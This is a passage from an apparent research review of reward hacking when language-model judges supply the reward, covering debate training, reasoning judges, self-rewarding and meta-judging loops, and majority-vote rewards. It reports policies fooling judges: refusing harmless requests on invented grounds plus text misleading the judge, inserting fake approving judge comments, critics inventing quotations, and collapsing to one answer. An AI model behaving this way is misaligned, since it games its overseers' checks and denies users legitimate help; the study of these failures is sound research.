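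A judge prompt can't prohibit these exploits by naming a feature to reject, since the sum in the example has the right form and no suspicious wording. The judge needs a way to discover that the sum is wrong, such as the commit-first judging that Zhou tested on similar problems. But with the one-line prompt, Qwen3 0.6B also accepted 97% of wrong answers that broke off at the length limit, and stating a condition in the prompt might prevent that.

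### The capability gap and the pace of hacking

A common view is that the gap in capability between policy and judge determines how quickly hacking sets in. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) states that the problem worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. This is plausible, since a stronger policy may make mistakes too subtle for the judge to notice. But most comparisons change the judge and keep the policy the same, which changes both the judge's skill and the gap, so they can't separate the two effects.

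Wang chose pairs in which the two point in opposite directions. One pair was the 0.5B policy with Qwen2.5 3B, and the other was the 1.5B policy with Qwen2.5 7B. The 3B judge was less skilled but had the larger advantage over its policy, with 6.3 times as many parameters compared with 4.9 times. Wang also measured the gap as

$$\text{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy})$$

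where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. By this measure, the gaps were 2.40 and 1.49. If a larger advantage protects the judge, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B one. Instead, its onset came at step 17, compared with step 45, and its plateau was twice as high. A second comparison of this kind had the same result, with onsets at steps 14 and 23.

The results for individual judges also count against the gap as an explanation. When the policy grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the judge's advantage shrank, so hacking should have started sooner. It started slightly sooner under Qwen2.5 7B, at step 45 instead of 49, but later under the other three judges that graded both policies. The results may be mixed because a more capable policy may make more convincing mistakes, but it makes fewer of them and earns more of its reward without hacking.

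The evidence is too weak to dismiss the gap altogether. Across the 12 pairs, the plateau correlated less strongly with the gap (−0.30) than with AUC, but the interval for the difference reaches zero. Neither measure reliably predicted the onset. Wang used only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge could solve about as many of the problems as the policy. A policy far more capable than its judge might behave differently.

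For now, a judge's ability to tell apart the policy's own answers is a better guide than the difference in size. A designer with some trusted labels can also measure this ability before training.

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared judges that score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The tasks were general instructions, most of which have no single right answer. The researchers used a "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as a substitute for the true reward. It scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and the researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

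The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then rewarded for scores close to the gold judge's. Each judge stayed frozen while its scores were used to train policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 GRPO steps.

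With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. KL regularization, the usual penalty on drift, didn't prevent it either. Liu and colleagues tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B judge, and the Llama policy hacked the judge at every weight.

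Training with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges appeared to succeed, as the policies' scores rose with both the training judge and the gold judge. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

The researchers inspected about 100 outputs and found that the Llama policy had stopped doing the tasks. It consistently declined harmless requests on invented grounds and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. The gold judge also gave these outputs high scores, so the second curve reflected a hack that worked on both judges.

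The strategy also worked on a judge outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, ranking this 8-billion-parameter model above several far more capable ones. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 91% and 86% on the two parts, close to OpenAI's o3.

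Reasoning judges may not be harder to fool, as the results for the other judges in the study suggest a different explanation. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of outputs (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement) and how the policies' gold scores later changed.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
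| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, did not imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, did not imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |

Gold scores rose only for policies trained with judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. Neither reasoning alone nor high agreement with the gold judge was enough. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and its policies still failed. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is essential. But imitation could also have copied the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to deceive the copy could deceive the original too. The gold scores can't distinguish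 these explanations because the policy also deceived the gold judge. Human ratings of outputs from before and after the sudden rise would help.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge that wrote about 43, 200 or 980 tokens before the score. Policies exploited the 43-token judge most severely, and those trained with the 200-token judge generally got lower gold scores than those trained with the 980-token judge. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute because the judge has to reason about every answer the policy samples. Running the judges took as many machines as training the policy.

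### Debate training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the judge read an opponent's criticism. In debate training, the policy plays two roles, using the same weights but a different prompt for each. The generator solves a problem, and the critic looks for errors in the solution.

1. The generator writes a solution that ends in a marked final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique, limited to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. Going over the limit costs it some reward.
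3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems, which resembled problems from a well-known American mathematics competition. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the same policy against either the same judge without a critic or a program that checked the final answer.

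Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many steps. The answer checker produced a peak of 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

of the difference. The gain at the peak is small. The stability afterwards is more useful, because a designer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop a run whose accuracy was about to fall.

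The judge's results fit this account. Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The correlation fell steadily without the critic and remained stable for much longer with it. The policy trained without a critic learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The frozen judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run.

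Some of this weakness may come from the prompts. Even in the runs without a critic, the instructions warned the policy about an opponent called Bob, and the judge prompt mentioned that Bob would win if the answer was wrong. This gave the policy a character to imitate. Removing Bob from both prompts would give a fairer comparison.

The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Slower training could account for some of the delay in hacking, though it doesn't easily explain the higher peak. Running the judge alone at the lower rate would show how much of the delay the lower rate explains. The results come from four debate runs with somewhat different settings, three runs without a critic, and one run with the answer checker.

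### What the critic learns

The critic's usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the answer. A different prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give convincing wrong answers, and training gradually overrode that instruction too. Instructions in a policy's own prompt can therefore lose their effect when the reward favours something else. The judge prompt has more lasting influence because it helps determine that reward.

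In early runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew long and it won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured longer arguments, so the hacking had moved from the generator to the critic. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The word limit prevented this hacking but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

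They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge sooner. A critique slowed the decline, and letting the generator write a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the standard judge, where rebuttals had not helped. However, when only the critic replied, it often invented quotations from the solution, and the weakened judge was easily swayed.

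*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain when a critic is useful. It tested debate on code and logic problems without training the debaters against the judge. Debate helped in three of five debater-judge pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read. Rebuttals made no measurable difference.

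The experiment with the weakened judge doesn't settle whether the capability gap determines the pace. Because the policy stayed the same, lowering the judge's skill also widened the gap, so their effects can't be separated. The researchers also left the judge's weights unchanged and only restricted how much it could write, so the result is just as much evidence that the judging procedure matters.

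Other changes to the procedure failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the policy write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell more steeply. In early experiments, using a critic that wasn't updated during training did no better than using no critic.

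Hacks seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the answer checker supplied the reward, the policy earned much more on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was smaller when a judge supplied the reward, with or without debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the policy could learn to use a hack everywhere after it works on only a few problems.

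### Strong judges and prompt wording

Simonds and colleagues concluded from their work with GPT-4o that strong judges need less careful prompts, and Wang's results partly support this. With the same one-line prompt and the smaller policy, replacing the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge with the 7B model cut the plateau from 0.98 to 0.37.

But the 7B judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers at its plateau. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge, a newer but smaller model, accepted about 1% on the same benchmark when it had to solve the problem before grading. The policies were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that having the judge solve the problem first can help more than nearly doubling its size. In Su's training run, a policy fooled GPT-4o with elaborate formatting, which shows that a capable judge can fail under a detailed prompt.

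A stronger judge may even benefit more from detailed instructions. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on pairs of responses, with and without reasoning. They also tried adding a rubric without reasoning. For the 4B model, reasoning raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 60% to 79%, while a rubric raised it to only 69%. On safety questions, the rubric did better:

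| Judge | No reasoning or rubric | Reasoning | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72% | 72% | 84% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 88% | 95% |

The safety rubrics explained what a proper refusal should contain and when refusing would be excessive. The designer chooses these standards, and a judge can't work them out by reasoning harder. The smallest model may not have been capable enough to apply the rubrics. The study didn't train policies against these judges, so it doesn't show whether the rubrics would keep helping during training.

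Liu and colleagues found the opposite problem with a strong judge, which better prompt wording didn't fix. Their prompt already told the judge to look for text written to obtain a high score and to rate such responses very low. After discovering a deceptive strategy that the judge had missed, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure, and added rules aimed at that strategy. The gold judge still failed to detect it with any version of the prompt.

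A stronger judge can make up for some vague phrasing in the prompt, but it still needs to be told what the designer counts as a good answer. A warning about bad answers may not enable it to recognize them reliably.

Asking a stronger model for a second opinion has similar limits. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial safety judge called Jev, which estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini, asked essentially the same question, caught none of them, and even frontier models caught at most one. The sample is small, and the wording of the question may be partly responsible, but the results show that models from different developers can miss the same faults.

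The same study changed the reward without changing the judge or its question. When the reward was one minus the probability of harm, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs, although four of the declines could have been due to chance. When the reward was instead 1 for any probability below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, such responses became more common in both runs. A response to which Jev assigned a 49% probability of harm earned as much as one it rated safe, so training did not push the policy to make that response safer.

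## A judge that learns along with the policy

Simonds and colleagues suspected that their policy stopped improving on integrals because its judge was a frozen copy of the original model. An obvious remedy is to let the current policy do the judging, as the first self-rewarding system did. The judge can then improve during training, but every policy update also changes the reward function, even if nobody edits the judge prompt.

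### How the reward moves under a fixed prompt

Let $r_t(\text{answers})$ be the average score that the model gives a set of answers after $t$ rounds of training, always with the same judge prompt. The average reward can rise from one round to the next for two reasons:

$$r_{t+1}(\text{new}) - r_t(\text{old}) = \big[r_{t+1}(\text{new}) - r_{t+1}(\text{old})\big] + \big[r_{t+1}(\text{old}) - r_t(\text{old})\big]$$

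The first bracket is the difference between the new and old answers' scores when the updated judge grades both. The second is the change in the judge's scores for the same old answers, which is zero if the judge is frozen but can account for most of the rise if it is co-trained. For example, if the average score goes from 3.0 to 4.0 but the updated judge gives the old answers 3.8, only 0.2 of the increase comes from the change in answers. A designer can check this without any labels by saving some old answers and grading them again with the updated judge, although even the 0.2 could come from reward hacking.

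Training usually doesn't reward leniency directly, because the program treats the scores as fixed numbers when it updates the weights. The judge changes as a side effect. It may catch more errors as the model gets better at mathematics, but it may also start to score long answers higher as the model learns to write them.

### Three iterations of the original loop

Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of judging. This model wrote and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained it with DPO on 3,964 pairs of those answers to produce a second model. They repeated the process with the second model, using 6,942 pairs, to produce a third. The five-point judge prompt stayed the same throughout.

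| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge without any new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because judging is a form of instruction following, which the model was learning to do better. But most of the improvement came before the loop started, when the worked examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3.0 points. The test also used human-written answers, so it doesn't show how well the judge handled the much longer answers that the policy now wrote.

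The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that response length may have influenced them. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning than in most other categories, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with Mistral 7B Instruct and also reported a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage longer answers have.

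| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

Only the first round produced a clear improvement. After that, the answers became half again as long and won slightly more often, but the length-controlled win rate fell nearly to its starting value.

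### Two internal rewards that disagree

A model trained with DPO contains a second reward besides the verdicts it gives when prompted as a judge. This reward is the quantity $s(y)$ in the DPO formula, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer, so it can also rank two answers. If self-rewarding works as intended, the two rankings should usually agree.

Zhou and colleagues found that the two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round for the basic Mistral 7B model, about as often as they would by chance. When two rankings disagree on a pair, one of them must be wrong. The prompted judge was especially weak in this case, choosing the better answer only about half the time on a separate benchmark with known labels.

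The remedy penalizes disagreement between the two signals. When one signal is confident about a pair, training moves the other towards it, and DPO uses only the pairs on which both agree. After three rounds, the basic model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. The instruction-tuned model reached 35.0%.

It's unclear how much of this comes from consistency. The method also compares answers in pairs, uses two judge templates and penalizes length. When Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time from the last round, the result fell by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, and every version still improved on the previous round. The two signals also share weights, so they can agree on the same mistake. Still, on the labelled benchmark, verdicts on which both signals agreed were correct more often than those of either signal alone.

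### Training the judge on its own judgments

Yuan and colleagues trained the model directly on judging only at the start. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; first released in July 2024) adds training for the judge inside the loop. The same Llama 3 8B model acts as policy, judge and *meta-judge*, which evaluates the judge's judgments.

1. The model writes seven responses to an instruction and judges each one 11 times with the five-point prompt.
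2. The program picks the response whose scores vary the most.
3. The model compares pairs of judgments of that response under a second prompt. This prompt repeats the five-point rubric and asks which judgment applies it more accurately. The model sees each pair in both orders.
4. The program converts the wins into ratings, much as in chess, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment to the lowest-rated one.

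Responses also provide training pairs, as in the original loop, but with a control on length. If the scores range from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, the program treats every response scoring at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

as about equally good and prefers the shortest of them. It rejects the longest response from a matching band at the bottom. With scores from 2.5 to 4.5 and $\rho$ set to 0.2, for example, the top band starts at 4.1, so a short response with 4.2 beats a long one with 4.5. The meta-judge favoured long judgments too, so Wu and colleagues also discarded pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

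They compared this with ordinary self-rewarding under the same length control. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With a meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters both with and without the meta-judge. The meta-judge's final lead of four points is encouraging, but one round earlier the lead was only 0.6 points. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with overlapping confidence intervals. Ordinary self-rewarding gained ten points in this experiment and didn't then decline as Zhou and colleagues' Mistral model did. The length control may therefore have mattered more than the meta-judge, but the models differ too much to be sure.

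The meta-judge can't correct a fault in the rubric, because its prompt contains the same rubric. A judgment that gives full marks to a fluent but false response can still win the comparison, since the rubric doesn't require responses to be true.

The scores can also drift upward. If the meta-judge slightly prefers the more generous of two judgments, DPO makes generous scores more common for every response. This does little harm until the scores bunch up at the top of the scale, where two responses that used to get 3.5 and 4.5 might both get 5, and the judge no longer separates them. Wu and colleagues trained on judgments only in the first two rounds, which gives the scores less chance to drift.

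*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the meta-judge and uses GRPO to train the model as both policy and judge at every step. Qwen3-8B writes four responses to an instruction and compares every pair four times, switching the order of the two responses in half of the comparisons. A response's reward depends on how often it wins. A judgment gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four responses and −1 if it contradicts it. To control length, *SERL* counts only comparisons between responses of similar length and gives shorter winners a larger reward.

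On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90% and the ordinary win rate from 55.07% to 69.88%. Average length fell slightly, so longer answers don't explain the gain. The length-controlled rate reached only 54.50% without the reward for judging and 54.01% without switching the order of the responses. In the latter case, the judge also became biased toward the second response.

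The reward for judging measures only consistency. If the judge always prefers the response with more headings, every verdict agrees with the overall ranking and earns a reward of 1. Because the rewards are all equal, GRPO has no signal to correct the bias. Ou and colleagues report improvements within 48 steps, which are too few to show whether the policy would eventually exploit such a bias. In many of the runs with frozen judges, exploitation took more than 48 steps to appear.

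### Judging one step at a time

Self-rewarding has worked less well in mathematics, where a single score for a long solution gives little indication of which part is wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human judgments 32% of the time, while its comparisons of single steps agreed 88% of the time.

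The policy proposed six versions of its next step, compared them in pairs, and continued from the best one. DPO trained it to prefer the best version to the worst, given the same earlier steps. Over three rounds, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Judging whole answers instead raised the smaller model's accuracy from 51.9% to 53.1% but lowered the larger one's from 57.1% to 55.8%.

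A program checked these results against the correct answers, so the gains aren't just higher rewards from the judge. But about four fifths of the larger model's average gain comes from two small contest sets. It solved three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC. The smaller model's gain of 3.8 points on the much larger MATH set is stronger evidence.

The judge's accuracy hardly changed. On 500 pairs of steps, the larger model chose the better one 95.6% of the time before and after the three rounds, and the smaller model went from 92.8% to 92.2%. Almost all of the judge's skill came from the initial examples, which Zhang and colleagues had selected with a grader trained on labelled reasoning steps and with OpenAI's o1. A policy can apparently improve for several rounds even if its co-trained judge does not become more accurate, provided the judge is accurate to begin with.

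The larger model's solutions to MATH problems shrank from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, but the average step grew from 61 to 97 in length, so total length barely changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to better individual steps but also note a link with the judge's preferences. When a judge compares steps, a policy can gain an advantage by putting more into each one.

### When a judge grades its own reasoning

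Sharing weights between the policy and its judge allows one kind of reward hacking that a frozen judge prevents. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found it in *RecurSE* while training a judge to decide, with reasons, whether another model's response meets each criterion in a rubric. A *checker*, which is a copy of the judge updated at every step, grades the judge's reasoning against a second rubric, and that grade is the only reward.

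In the first version, the judge and checker prompts both asked for a "YES" or "NO" verdict. An update that made the model more likely to write "YES" as the judge also made it more likely to write "YES" as the checker, where each "YES" increased the reward. Liu and colleagues then changed only the checker's output, to a single score from 0 to 4. The table compares steps 10 and 100.

| | Both write YES or NO | Checker gives a score |
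|---|---|---|
| Judge's share of YES verdicts | 73.0% → 79.1% | 70.7% → 69.5% |
| Reward | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Judge's accuracy on validation data | 72.9% → 73.0% | 72.4% → 78.7% |

Rewards rose in both cases, but accuracy improved only when the formats differed. A single score also differs from a set of yes-or-no verdicts because it is an overall impression rather than a count. Having the checker write "PASS" or "FAIL" for each criterion would show whether the shared words alone caused the problem.

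The better format didn't make it safe to train indefinitely. Liu and colleagues monitored the run on 100 prompts with human-verified labels, which never entered the reward. They combined the judge's accuracy $A$ with the checker's average error $e$, measured as a fraction of its scale:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

Training depends on the difference between two scores, and the checker's error can affect both. For the 9-billion-parameter model, $V$ peaked near step 130 of 200.

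| | Before training | Near step 130 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on medical responses | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

A designer who tracked only the difficult criteria would have kept the final version, even though it was worse on every other measure in the table. The exact peak is uncertain because the 95% interval for $V$ there is 0.685 to 0.797, but the other measures support stopping around then. A 27-billion-parameter model declined much less by the end, so the right stopping point depends on the model.

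With a frozen checker, the judge reached only 62.7% on difficult criteria, and its accuracy on medical responses ended at 76.0%, lower than where it started. A separate 27-billion-parameter checker did nearly as well as the co-trained one on difficult criteria and better on summaries, but worse on medical responses. The judge was reading other models' writing, so these results don't show what would happen if a policy were also being trained to get higher scores from the judge.

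Liu and colleagues used the trained judge to choose pairs for one round of DPO on a 27-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 80.9% to 81.5%, compared with 79.0% when the untrained judge chose the pairs.

### Agreement as a reward

Self-rewarding training can be done without a judge prompt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* used none in its majority-vote experiment, which collapsed late in training. A 7-billion-parameter policy answered each mathematics question 32 times, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

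Rewarding answers that match the majority vote works at first because the majority is usually more accurate than a single attempt. On competition problems, the policy initially improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed, and the policy began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

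The reward explains why. If the policy gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, its average reward over many samples is close to

$$\max_a\, p_a$$

which is simply how often it gives its favourite answer. Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts say 12 and 10 say 15. The average reward is 14/32, or 0.44. Training makes 12 more common, and once 20 attempts say 12, the reward is 0.63, even if the correct answer is 15.

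This only explains why the policy becomes more confident in its answer to each question. It learns to give the same answer to every question because it trains on a steady supply of new ones. To earn the full reward by solving the problems, the policy would have to reach the same result on every attempt at each new problem. Always writing the same number also earns the full reward and requires no mathematics, because the reward compares the answers only with one another and doesn't penalize answers unrelated to the question. The researchers saw no such collapse on a set of just 30 problems. They suggest that the policy soon settled on an answer to each problem and then had nothing left to learn.

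Holding out 1% of the training problems, with correct answers, was enough to find a good point to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and the policy kept improving over three passes through the data. Choosing the easy problems by how often the policy agreed with itself, without using correct answers, also worked.

The third remedy was to fix the target answers in advance, using the starting model's majority answers. Training was then stable and the results were comparable. The policy could no longer raise its reward by changing the target, and always writing the same number would match few of the stored answers. This resembles Zhou's blind solving, with the frozen starting model as the solver. It has the same weakness, since the policy also learns the solver's mistakes.

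### What the 2026 guarantees prove

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of repeated self-rewarding. Their reward is not a prompted verdict. It is the log-probability that the current model gives its own response:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Each round increases this reward while limiting how far the model moves. With $\beta$ as the strength of that limit, solving their training objective exactly gives

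$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a question has two possible responses, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The first response's probability rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two, whether the response is right or wrong. An exact update never changes which response is most probable.

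The theorem deals with the harder case in which the model learns from $n$ samples per round. Let $y_T^*$ be the model's own most probable response after $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the probability that the model gives this response a probability of no more than $1-\delta$ is at most

$$\frac{F + D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \quad\text{where}\quad F = 1/\sqrt{c} \quad\text{and}\quad D_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

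$\gamma$ measures the smallest lead of the top response over the runner-up, and the constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any question in any round. $\kappa_0$ depends on the starting model. It is the average of one divided by the probability of that model's top response, so it is large when the model is unsure. Fu and colleagues emphasize that $D_T$, the only term containing $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and they conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

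That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. Because $c$ covers the starting model too, none of the probabilities in $\kappa_0$ can be lower than $c$, so $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{c}$. The term that disappears is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so for a given $c$, further rounds improve the bound by at most a factor of two, no matter how many there are. The theorem also assumes that $c$ stays above zero throughout training, which a guarantee of stability should ideally prove.

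More importantly, the bound concerns the model's confidence, not its correctness. Fu and colleagues call $y_T^*$ the "optimal" response, but it is only the response the model is most likely to write. A model that confidently gave the same wrong response every time would fully satisfy the guarantee.

The theory is therefore closer to majority voting than to a prompted judge. A judge prompt is useful because it can lead the model to prefer a response that it was less likely to write. The theorem does not cover that case, or the effects of a rubric, a preference for length or a change in how the model applies the prompt. Confidence can also be a poor reward for open-ended tasks. In Ou and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 52.4% before training and 52.1% after training with a method that rewards confidence. A guarantee for a prompted judge would need assumptions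 about how often the judge is right about the policy's current answers, and about how that accuracy changes as the judge and the policy learn together.
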